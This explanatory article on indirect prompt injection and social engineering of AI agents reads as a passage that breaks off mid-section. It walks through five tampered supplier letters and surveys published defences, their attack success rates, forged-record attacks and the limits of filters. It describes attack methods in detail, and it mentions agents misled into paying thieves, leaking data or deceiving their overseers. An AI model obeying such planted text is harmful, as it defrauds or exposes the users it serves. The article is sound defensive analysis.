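# Social engineering of AI systems through the documents they read

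## How an AI system reads a document and how the document can mislead it

Companies and private users now give AI assistants work that involves a lot of reading, such as sorting an inbox, summarising a contract, comparing products on web pages or paying bills. Most of these assistants run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers usually call an assistant an agent when it can also act, for example by sending a message or making a payment. Much of what an assistant reads comes from neither its user nor its developer. Here, *document* means any email, web page, file or tool result from these outside sources that the assistant reads while working for its user.

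Whoever writes a document can try to influence the assistant that reads it. One way is technical, such as including text that a program picks up but a human reader can't see. The other is social engineering, which means using deception or persuasion, rather than breaking a technical barrier, to get someone to believe or do something. It works on people, as when a caller pretends to be from your bank, and it also works on language models, partly because of how they take in text.

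### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that chat models also "continue a sequence of tokens". The conversation a user sees on the screen reaches the model as one long string.

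The string does have some structure. As Hugging Face describes it, a developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role: system for the developer's standing directions, user for the person's requests, and assistant for the model's own replies. A template then turns the list into a single sequence, with control tokens to show where each role begins. Agents have another role for outside material, such as the text of a web page. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that system directions are meant to outrank the user's messages, and that outside content should be "incorporated, but never obeyed".

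Control tokens sit in the same sequence as all the other tokens, and they only have an effect because training taught the model to treat the text after them in a certain way. Databases can separate commands from data much more reliably. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the contents of the field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no counterpart to this, because a model has no separate channels for data and instructions and only predicts the next token. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes role labels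 and delimiters as useful engineering but not a hard boundary.

Experiments also support this. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models that were then state of the art and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions and data apart. Rewriting the prompts and fine-tuning the models (training them further) didn't produce reliable separation without making the models less useful. Those models are now old, so the result may not fully apply to newer ones. But Ye and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which moving instructions from one role to another often didn't change the models' output.

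Why not simply cut the document's influence? Write $u$ for the user's request, $d$ for the document and $y$ for the answer, so that the model gives answer $y$ with probability $P(y \mid u, d)$. Suppose a developer managed to make this the same for every document:

$$P(y \mid u, d) = P(y \mid u, d') \quad \text{for all } d, d'.$$

A document can mislead an AI assistant because the assistant needs information from it to do its task. If an assistant were unaffected by what documents say, no document could mislead it, but it would write the same summary of every contract. An assistant that pays an invoice has to get the amount and the due date from the invoice.

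A narrower, more realistic goal is therefore for the model to take information from outside text without letting that text change its goals or permissions. Researchers pursue this through instruction-data separation, which uses marking or training to make a model obey its user's text and treat a document's text only as material. This does not address false information in the document. A wrong account number in $d$ changes $y$ in the same way a right one does, and the assistant needs that dependence to do its job.

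### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. At first it mostly meant what is now called direct prompt injection, in which a user types something to override the developer's instructions, perhaps to get at content the developer has blocked. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places text in a document to make the AI system that reads it do something its user did not ask for. The attacker never needs access to the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application.

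Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve. They tried this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected it even when the user could not see them. An attacker could also send the instructions by email, or get a user to copy them from a website and paste them in. The team compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because the text could change what the application did next. They also described a less noticeable harm that requires no tools, in which the assistant gives its user a false summary or leaves out a source.

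These demonstrations are now out of date, because developers have since trained models to resist plain orders of this kind. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

Definitions of prompt injection don't yet fully reflect that change. David C describes indirect injection as text that the system treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering and likens it to phishing, but also defines it by the "malicious instructions" that a third party injects. Under the broader definition above, the text only has to lead the system to do something its user didn't ask for, which a lie can do even if the text contains no instruction.

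Many of the standard protections are format-level defences, which act on how a text is encoded, displayed, marked or phrased as a command, without judging whether its content is true. Examples include stripping out invisible characters, wrapping a document in tags, and training a model to ignore commands inside those tags.

David C tells organisations to expect prompt injection to remain a residual risk, meaning a risk that is still present after defences are in place. David C also warns that no product will remove it, and that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. David C bases this argument on how models work rather than on a trial of particular defences, and says only that prompt injection *may* never be fully preventable. Even if someone eventually builds a model that separates instructions from data perfectly, some risk would remain,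 because a document can mislead a model without containing instructions.

### Five versions of a supplier's letter

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to pay its invoices. The assistant can read incoming letters, look up supplier records, make payments and send files. Company policy is to phone a supplier, on a number already on file, before accepting any change to its bank details. A clerk asks the assistant to deal with the post, which includes a letter that appears to come from a long-standing supplier, with an invoice for goods that did arrive. An attacker has tampered with the letter in one of five ways.

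1. The letter contains an order, in invisible text, to pay the money into an account that the attacker controls.
2. The letter contains the same order in plain view.
3. The letter contains a false statement that the supplier's bank account has changed, along with the new details.
4. The letter contains a false rule: changes that a supplier confirms in writing need no telephone check.
5. The letter contains a pretext: the company's payment records must go to an "audit portal" to complete the reconciliation, which is the routine matching of payments against invoices.

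Versions 1 and 2 command the assistant. Versions 3 to 5 mislead it by what they mean.

An assistant with perfect instruction-data separation would never obey anything in a document. Versions 1 and 2 would fail against it, whether the order is visible or hidden. Version 3 could still succeed because it contains no order. The clerk and the assistant both aim to pay the supplier, and the letter makes a false claim about where the money should go. If the assistant believes the claim, it sends the payment to a thief while following its user's request as well as it can.

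Version 4 uses a false rule, which is a made-up standard of judgement that the document states and the model then applies to the user's task. The rule doesn't name an account or move money on its own. It becomes dangerous when there is a change of account to approve, because it removes the check that would have exposed the fraud. The assistant may know that the company telephones its suppliers and still conclude that this case is exempt.

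A pretext, as in version 5, is an invented situation that makes a harmful action look like a normal step of the task. The loss in this version is data, not money. It is also the hardest version to distinguish from a command. "Records must go to the portal" is worded as a statement about a procedure but is in practice a request, and a model trained to ignore commands in documents might well ignore it too. Version 5 differs from version 2, which gives an order without a reason, in that the attacker invents a reason that makes sending the files look like part of what the clerk asked for.

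A human clerk opening the same five letters would never notice version 1 and would probably find version 2 bizarre. Versions 3 to 5 could fool a person, and nothing about them is specific to AI.

### A similar line in "AI Agent Traps"

*AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts hostile content into six categories by the part of the agent it targets. Two of the categories come close to the commanding and misleading halves of the supplier's letter.

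Content injection traps target an AI system's perception by hiding commands in a page's underlying code, where a program reads them but a person looking at the screen doesn't see them. Version 1 is a simple example. Franklin and colleagues cite a study by Verma and Yadav that used 280 web pages, in which instructions planted in the code altered AI-generated summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model.

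Semantic manipulation traps target an agent's reasoning "without issuing overt commands". The paper describes three kinds. The first uses slanted or authoritative wording to tilt the agent's conclusions. The second gets a harmful request past a checking system by framing it as something acceptable, for instance a training exercise. In the third, which the authors call persona hyperstition, public stories about a model's character re-enter its input and shape how it behaves.

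Of the remaining four categories, cognitive state traps corrupt an agent's memory, knowledge base or learning, and behavioural control traps use explicit commands to make it act for the attacker. Systemic traps cause failures across many agents at once, and human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to deceive the person who oversees it.

The versions of the letter don't fit these categories exactly. Version 2, the visible order, falls under behavioural control rather than content injection. Version 3 is semantic manipulation by the general definition, but when someone plants the same false statement in a knowledge base that the agent searches later, Franklin and colleagues file it under cognitive state. Version 5 uses a misleading story to make the agent leak data, which they treat as behavioural control. They say that the categories can overlap, which is to be expected because the scheme sorts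 attacks by the component they hit, and one lie can pass through several components.

Their evidence for semantic manipulation is also mostly about slant. They cite Germani and Spitale, who found that models judged the same text differently when the researchers changed the name of its author, and Shafiei and colleagues, who found that the words "more" and "less" pushed answers to logically equivalent maths problems in different directions. These results support the claim that wording can influence a model without any command. They don't show how often a model will accept a flat lie about a bank account, which needs separate experiments.

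Some of the other categories have even less evidence behind them. The Google DeepMind paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories as more theoretical than the rest, although The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as claiming that every type of trap has a documented proof-of-concept attack.

Other researchers have built on the scheme. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) turned four of the six categories into test scenarios, though for semantic manipulation it used only persona hyperstition, the kind least like a supplier's letter. *AgentLSD* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents that do security work, makes a distinction much closer to the one in the letter. Some of its traps try to make the agent follow an instruction, while others fabricate evidence or push it towards a wrong hypothesis. It arranges them on a spectrum from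 openly redirecting the agent to manipulating its surroundings. This suits version 5 rather well, since an "audit portal" is partly a request and partly a false picture of the task.

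## What format-level defences remove and what they leave

A company worried about tampered letters could put several format-level defences between its post and its invoice assistant. Researchers usually measure these defences by attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt and in how hard they make the attacks, so a 2% rate in one study isn't necessarily better than 8% in another.

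### Cleaning the text

The shallowest defence works on the file itself. A program removes whatever a human reader would not see in a web page or email and keeps the visible text. It may also normalise characters, replacing unusual variants of a letter with the standard one so that disguised words become ordinary again.

Some browsing agents already do part of this. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a page-reading tool that strips out a page's tags and invisible content before the model gets the rest, and reports versions of it in Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. This cleaning can completely defeat version 1 of the supplier's letter, because it removes the order along with the invisible text, but only if the program covers the trick the attacker used. It does nothing about version 2, where the order is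 as visible as the rest of the letter.

Many filters also delete known attack phrases. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) points out that simple disguises such as re-encoding get past most of these filters, and that a finite list of patterns can't cover every phrasing an attacker might use. Normalising the characters first undoes some disguises but doesn't catch new wording.

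### Marking where outside text begins

Another option is to leave the order in place and tell the model which text came from outside. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to do this, developed at Microsoft. Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document. Datamarking inserts a symbol between its words. Encoding rewrites the whole document in a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read. With each method, the developer also explains the marking in the system prompt and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

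To test delimiters, datamarking and encoding, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with an order to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without any defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to 0%. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, so the researchers recommend it only for more capable models, such as GPT-4 at the time. They advise against delimiters altogether, because an attacker who learns what the symbols are can type them too.

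This was an easy test because an attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task and returned the keyword alone. A lie about a bank account could never have counted, since a misled assistant carries on with its task.

Spotlighting did less well in later tests, even against plain commands. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, re-ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks and some of the material they read contains attack text. Across three smaller models, the standard attack succeeded on average 28.3% of the time with spotlighting and 30.5% without any defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that when spotlighting works, it is mainly because the inserted symbols break up the tokens of phrases that trigger a model into obeying. If that's right, spotlighting helps even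 less against a false statement, which needs no trigger phrase.

Hines and colleagues aim to make a text's provenance (where it came from and who could have altered it) clearer to the model while "preserving its semantic content", so that the model can still do useful work with the text. They don't claim to deal with false statements, and the bank details in version 3 are part of the content that their method preserves.

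### Reserved tokens

Delimiters are weak partly because anyone can type them. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by reserving certain tokens for the software's use. A front end takes the prompt and the document separately, joins them with the reserved tokens, and filters out text in the document that could disrupt the format. The combined query then goes to a model that the team trained on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the document, which the model had to learn to ignore.

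Chen, Piet and colleagues built StruQ to stop planted commands, and they counted an attack as successful if the model followed the planted instruction. In tests on Llama and Mistral models with StruQ, every handwritten attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. On Llama, StruQ cut the success rate of attacks written by another language model from 97% to 9%. The hardest attacks to stop came from an automated search tuned to the target model, and StruQ reduced their success rate only from 97% to 58%. The researchers accept that StruQ is not yet fully secure.

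StruQ gives the model a reliable boundary between the clerk's request and the supplier's letter. The false bank details are in the letter, so the model correctly treats them as data.

### Training against planted commands

*SecAlign* (2024) goes deeper into the model, with a form of training that compares pairs of answers. Write $u$ for the user's request and $d$ for the document, as before, and let $i$ be an unrelated instruction that the researchers plant in the document. The model receives the input $x$, which consists of $u$ together with the altered document. The preferred answer, $y_w$, is a good answer to $u$ based on the original $d$, as if $i$ were not there. The rejected answer, $y_l$, is a response to $i$. For either answer $y$, let

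$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before the training began. So $g(y)$ measures how much likelier the answer has become. Training then minimises the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))}\right),$$

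where the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss shrinks as the model comes to favour $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than it did originally.

This formula does not depend on whether $d$ is true. The preferred answer is the one that follows from the document with the planted instruction removed. If the document gives a false account number and the user asks for it, the preferred answer contains that false number.

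On Llama3-8B-Instruct, SecAlign reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8%. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that the same method made agents built on larger models much less useful. During training, SecAlign always plants its instruction at the end of the document, and the models had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. The team fixed this by planting about half of the instructions at the beginning. With that change, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters completed 84.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, up from 15.5%. Attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model.

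In one of those AgentDojo tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment accordingly. A model trained without the repair returned an empty answer, while the repaired model began reading the file. The user wants this behaviour, but it also means that anyone who can alter the notice can alter the payment. Researchers have also tested false rules against StruQ and SecAlign, and a later section gives the results.

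The low success rates for commands can also rise sharply against an adaptive attacker, who sees how a defence responds and revises the text accordingly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences this way, some of them designed to stop users from misusing a model rather than to stop prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers reported rates near zero for the majority of the defences. Success rates exceeded 95% against both an earlier version of Meta-SecAlign and spotlighting, though the spotlighting they describe is the delimiter kind. Models have improved since then, but Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that stronger adaptive attackers still get commands past the most robust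 models they tested. So versions 1 and 2 of the letter remain a threat, even though format-level defences are designed to stop them.

### Deleting commands before the model reads them

Some tools remove commands from a document before the model reads it, rather than relying on the model to ignore them. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) uses a small classifier trained to flag each token in a tool result that belongs to an instruction aimed at an AI system. It deletes those tokens and passes on the rest. The team chose a classifier that can't follow instructions, so that an attacker couldn't give it orders. The best version of CommandSans cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o from 34.67% to 3.48%, with no significant loss of usefulness.

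The classifier learned from examples in which GPT-4 had labelled instructions to AI systems but not instructions to people. In one example, an email asks its human recipient to send some documents and make a payment to the writer's bank account, and also gives an order to an email assistant. GPT-4 labelled only the order to the assistant, so the classifier learns to leave the payment request alone. This is sensible, because business letters are full of requests and a tool that deleted them all would be useless. But version 5 of the supplier's letter reads like one of these requests, and even version 2 might get through if the attacker addressed the order to the clerk.

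Harmful content can also survive when the tool works as intended. In a test where a model answered questions about computer code, Das and colleagues found that CommandSans correctly neutralised the malicious instructions but left the accompanying malicious code. The attack success rate fell only from 35.5% to 35.0%.

The team also invited experts to try to get past the defence. One of 360 submissions succeeded, by recasting the order as a set of compliance rules. Das and colleagues call this "semantic reframing" and acknowledge it as a limitation of any defence that detects instructions. They also take the low count as a sign that attackers are much more limited without explicit commands. That conclusion seems too strong for lies in general, because an attack succeeded in this challenge only if it made the agent send an email when the user had only asked for a summary. Getting a false statement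 into the summary would not have counted.

Other tools use a second language model to clean up the document. *CausalArmor* (2026) prompts one to remove instructions, commands and hidden text while keeping the "factual data" relevant to the user's request. A new account number looks like factual data and is highly relevant to paying an invoice, so it would most likely stay. The tool in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) also tries to keep as much harmless, task-relevant text as possible while pruning suspicious sentences.

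*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a method that extracts only the data the agent needs, in the format the agent expects, and discards everything else. The reasoning is that a planted instruction can't pass for a date or an amount. A false account number still fits the expected format, so version 3 gets through. Versions 4 and 5 might not, if the assistant only needs a few fixed fields from an invoice. The protection is weaker when the clerk asks the assistant to deal with the post, because the assistant then has to read whole letters to learn what they are about.

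*VIGIL* (2026) goes further than the other tools, at least in its written directions. It cleans tool descriptions, the short texts that explain what each of an agent's tools does, and its directions list "false or manipulative statements" among the things to delete. This is more reasonable to ask for a tool description than for a letter, because a description only needs to explain the tool, and any claim beyond that stands out. The directions also call for deleting attempts to specify concrete values, which would remove the amount and the account number from any invoice, honest or not.

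The nearest thing to an exception is the sanitiser in SPILLWAY, which uses fixed rules and no model. Besides commands to the agent, it deletes any claim in the data that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account. It would probably catch version 3, but it would also delete these details from the letter of a supplier who really had changed banks, because the rule checks what a statement is about and not whether it is true. This may well be worthwhile for bank details, since the company wants to confirm such changes by phone anyway. But someone has to foresee each kind of lie, so although Lim and colleagues used four attack examples to help develop their rules on addresses and changed accounts, a false refund amount or deadline would need further rules.

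The full SPILLWAY system stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks from redirecting an action to the attacker's target. This result is weak evidence of how well the sanitiser works, because the system also checks where each payment or message is going. When Lim and colleagues tested that check without the sanitiser on one of the three models, it stopped every attack.

### The five letters after each defence

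The table shows what would happen to each version of the supplier's letter, based on how the defences work rather than on a trial with the letters.

| Defence | 1. Hidden order | 2. Visible order | 3. False statement | 4. False rule | 5. Pretext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden text | Gone, if the program covers that trick | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Spotlighting | Stays with a mark; the model may ignore it | Same as 1 | Stays with a mark | Stays with a mark | Stays with a mark |
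| StruQ | Stays; the model usually ignores it | Same as 1 | Stays | Stays | Stays; the model may ignore it as a request |
| SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign | Stays; the model usually ignores it | Same as 1 | Stays | Stays | Stays; the model may ignore it as a request |
| CommandSans | Usually gone, if it addresses an AI system | Same as 1 | Stays | Stays | Stays, if it reads as a request to staff |
| Tool Result Parsing | Usually gone | Usually gone | Stays | Gone, if the task needs only fixed fields | Same as 4 |
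| SPILLWAY's sanitiser | Gone, if a rule matches | Same as 1 | Probably gone, as an honest notice would be | Stays | Stays, unless it addresses the agent |

An entry of "stays" for versions 3 to 5 in the table means that the meaning of the text reaches the model intact. The model may still treat the text as suspicious, but the defence does not help it do so. Another approach is to use classifiers that look for malicious meaning, and the next section covers the difficulties with these.

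### Forged structure

One kind of attack falls between emails that give the assistant orders and emails that mislead it. Suppose the assistant's mail tool returns each email as a record with separate fields for the sender, subject and body. An attacker can write an email whose body imitates a second record with a different sender. The model may then read the email as two and treat the second as coming from someone the company trusts. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. The email contains a falsehood about the system's own records and doesn't need to give the assistant an order.

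Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models returned the forged information in 31% to 43% of attacks with JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33% to 100% of attacks with lists of the buttons and links on a web page. They often accepted inexact imitations of records that a conventional program would have read as plain text.

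The team also compared forged data with ordinary planted commands by running both attacks on an agent built on GPT-5.2, using AgentDojo and no extra defences. Planted commands succeeded 0.2% of the time and forged data 49.1%. OpenAI had already trained this model to resist commands in outside text, and the training evidently worked, but it didn't help the model tell which parts of the data it could trust.

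Software can protect its format by adding a random code to each field name, which an attacker who writes the document in advance can't reproduce. In tests on JSON, this lowered the attack success rate to between 0% and 3%, and most models answered ordinary questions about as well as before. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, already used random identifiers for page elements, and an attack that worked on three other browsing agents failed against it. Choi and colleagues also tried deleting quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from outside text. This was about as effective on JSON, but it damaged web addresses and file paths, and the share of ordinary questions answered correctly dropped from 81–85% to 68–72%.

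In the full agent, random codes reduced the attack success rate only from 49.1% to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in an account history that the agent then included in a total. The agent never had to look up a particular field, so the missing code didn't stop it from using the fake item. The method also can't protect running text, which has no named fields to attach the codes to.

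Formatting can help against forged records because the software already has the correct information. The mail service records who sent each message, and a better format passes this information to the model without letting the sender change it. For the bank details in version 3, the software has no such information to pass on. The company has only the old account number on file, and a genuine letter about a new account would contradict it just as a fraudulent one would.

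## Why no filter can sort honest from misleading meaning by the text alone

Nearly all format-level defences let the false bank details in version 3 of the letter reach the model. A better defence of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because no filter can tell honest from misleading meaning by the text alone.

### Defences that keep the meaning

Write $x$ for the text of a document, $m(x)$ for its meaning and, from now on, $d$ for a defence, so that $d(x)$ is the text that reaches the model. A defence keeps the meaning if

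$$m(d(x)) = m(x).$$

Suppose the reader's answer depends only on the meaning of the text, so that the answer is $F(m(x))$ for some fixed function $F$. Then

$$F(m(d(x))) = F(m(x)),$$

and the reader gives the same answer with the defence as without it. A letter that fooled the assistant before will still fool it.

Both premises need checking. The first is true for the visible lie in version 3 but false for version 1, because deleting a hidden instruction changes what the text means to a program.

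The second premise is only roughly true. Language models also react to wording and labels, so marking a text as untrusted may lead a model to give it less weight. But the honest supplier's letter also comes from outside and gets the same mark. If the mark makes the assistant less willing to act on a thief's account number, it has the same effect on a real supplier's. Some companies would accept that, particularly if the assistant asks the clerk when in doubt instead of ignoring the letter.

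### One letter, two senders

A defence can escape this argument by judging what texts mean and blocking those it considers false, but a filter that sees only the text has to treat identical messages alike. For example, a supplier that changes banks may send its customers a short, polite notice with the new details, and a thief posing as the supplier can send the same notice, word for word.

Let $p$ be the share of letters with exactly the text $x$ that are misleading. If the filter passes $x$, it is wrong about a share $p$ of them, and if it flags $x$, it is wrong about a share $1-p$. So

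$$\text{error}(x) \ge \min(p,\ 1-p).$$

A filter can't reduce its error rate by randomizing its verdicts. If it flags $x$ with probability $q$, its error rate is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$, which always lies between $p$ and $1-p$. If 100 letters share the same wording and thieves sent three of them, every filter makes at least three errors per hundred on average, regardless of the size of its model or the quality of its training data.

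The two letters differ only in the account number, because the thief has to give an account that the thief controls. A supplier that owned that account could honestly send the same number, and a filter that has only the letter can't find out who owns it. The false rule in version 4 could appear word for word in an honest letter, because "Changes confirmed in writing need no telephone check" is the actual policy at some companies, though not at the clerk's.

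The formula also counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they rarely are. If paying a thief does more than about 32 times as much harm as a false alarm, flagging all 100 letters does less harm than passing them all. But such a rule, like SPILLWAY's sanitiser, sorts letters by topic, and someone still has to find out which three are false.

The bound matters more in practice when attackers imitate honest writers well. When attackers write clumsily, few honest letters look like theirs, $p$ is close to 1 for their texts, and a filter can do well. But an attacker who has seen a genuine notice can copy its wording.

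Hostile software installation guides, for example, can look like honest ones, because honest guides are also full of commands that an agent is supposed to carry out. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in such guides telling the agent to leak private data, then tested 12 rule-based and 6 model-based defences. Neither group detected the instructions reliably without an unacceptable number of false alarms. None of the 15 people in their user study noticed the instructions either. Because these attacks told the agent to do something, they are closer to the pretext in version 5 than to a plain lie, which would presumably be even harder to spot.

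### What counts as the text alone

A filter may use much more than a list of forbidden phrases, so it matters which kinds of information the identical-letters argument covers.

A filter can check a document's style, and odd grammar or unusual urgency can expose a careless attacker, but a letter copied from a genuine one has the same style as the original.

Perhaps surprisingly, this limit applies even to a filter with general knowledge of the world. A filter built on a language model has learned a great deal about banks and companies, and once training ends, this knowledge is a fixed part of the function that turns a text into a verdict. It helps the filter catch claims that are false everywhere, such as the name of a bank that doesn't exist, but it doesn't include the account that a particular supplier opened last week.

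Anyone can type a supplier's name at the bottom of a letter, but the mail service keeps its own record of where each message came from. With that record, a filter can accept the supplier's letter and reject an identical one from a thief, unless the thief has broken into the supplier's real mailbox. Checking provenance this way, like searching the supplier's records, relies on information outside the text.

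Some newer filters also look at the user's request. The detector in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) takes the request and the whole tool result as input and then judges each sentence. *PromptSleuth* (2025) describes a filter that looks for a shift away from the user's task. Both should help with version 2, where the order has nothing to do with the clerk's purpose. Neither helps with two identical letters, because the clerk's request is the same whichever letter arrives. A false account number doesn't shift the task either, which is still to pay the supplier. The context-aware detector was also trained on clean documents with separate malicious goals inserted at random points. This teaches a model to notice sentences that seem out of place, but a letter about an invoice can be expected to contain bank details.

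### Input classifiers and "AI firewalls"

Developers often put a classifier between an agent and outside content to block hostile texts before the agent reads them. OpenAI's March 2026 post on designing agents to resist prompt injection calls this "AI firewalling". OpenAI reports that such systems usually miss fully developed social engineering attacks, because classifying the input becomes as hard as "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. OpenAI bases this on experience and gives no detection rates, but it agrees with the identical-letters argument, where the missing context is whatever would distinguish the thief's letter from the supplier's.

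Some detectors can't detect a lie even in principle. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) discusses DataSentinel, which gives a model an instruction along with the suspect text and raises an alarm if the text diverts the model from that instruction. A text that only makes a false claim doesn't divert the model, so it triggers no alarm. An undetected lie may still fail to mislead a model, though. The same paper cites Thornton (2026), who planted comments in code claiming that someone had already audited it. The comments didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

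Other detectors react mainly to wording that sounds harmful. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three published detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. Each scores a text from 0 to 1 by its estimated probability of being an attack. Biswas set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection would trigger it, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text. The detectors missed from 1% to 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. The missed attacks scored 0.01 or less on average, so a company that trusted the scores would have considered them almost certainly safe.

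To find the cause, Biswas varied the wording of the planted instructions (harmful or harmless in tone) and their position (alone or inside a document). The detectors responded much more to harmful content than to the presence of a planted instruction. A general-purpose language model used as the judge also missed harmless-sounding instructions that took over a model's behaviour. A polite notice of new bank details would give such detectors even less to react to, since it contains neither harmful wording nor an instruction to the assistant.

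A larger language model used as the filter would interpret the supplier's letter better, but, as *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* points out, it would inherit the weaknesses of the model it protects. If the letter convinces the assistant, it may well convince a similar model placed in front of it.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a filter that did well on lies would have trouble with how rare they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one document in 10,000 is misleading, and that a classifier catches 95% of misleading documents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 10,000 documents it will correctly flag 0.95 on average and wrongly flag 1% of 9,999, which is 99.99. The share of flags that are right, known as the precision, is

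$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 99.99} \approx 0.0094,$$

or about one flag in 106. If a clerk needs five minutes to check each flag, the company spends almost nine hours of work for every lie it finds. That could be a bargain when the lie would have cost the company a large payment, but hardly anyone would do it for newsletters. Automatic blocking would be worse still, as it would stop about a hundred honest documents for each misleading one.

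Catching more misleading documents barely improves precision. A classifier that caught all of them would still be right only once in 101 flags. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% helps much more, raising precision to about one in 12. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a system that catches 90% of deceptive interactions. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, its interventions are right 47.6% of the time when one interaction in 100 is deceptive, but only 8.3% of the time when one in 1,000 is.

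Researchers who test detectors for planted commands therefore pay close attention to results at low false-alarm rates. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, because a system that screens every tool output checks far more harmless outputs than hostile ones. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) measured this for several detectors on an unfamiliar mixture of data and found that they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. Even at the highest of these rates, only about one flag in 800 would be correct in the invented example.

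The 1% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors. On data similar to its training data, one scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught. But it wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so the result isn't an estimate of false alarms in ordinary use. However, an invoice assistant has to handle similarly difficult cases, such as honest notices of new bank details.

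*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) provides the closest measurement for deception. It examined language models as judges of whether another model's output contained hidden manipulation. GPT-4.1's precision fell sharply when 5% of the outputs were manipulative. In the invented example, misleading documents are 500 times rarer than that.

A company can make a larger share of its flags correct by checking fewer documents. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests concentrating on high-value decisions, where deception is more common among the cases checked. Suppose the invoice company applies its classifier only to letters that announce new bank details, and that one in 50 of these is fraudulent. If the error rates stay the same, about two flags in three are correct.

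They probably wouldn't stay the same, because honest and fraudulent texts look most alike in these letters. If thieves copy genuine notices exactly, the classifier flags the same share of both, and a flagged letter is no more likely to be fraudulent than any other in the pile. Narrowing the pile is still worthwhile because it makes it practical for the company to phone about every remaining letter, and those calls can separate fraudulent letters from honest ones when the classifier can't.

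### What the proofs about filters cover

Several researchers have proved mathematical limits on filters, and these are easy to mistake for proofs about lies. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) covers the best-known theorem, which is narrower than the headline.

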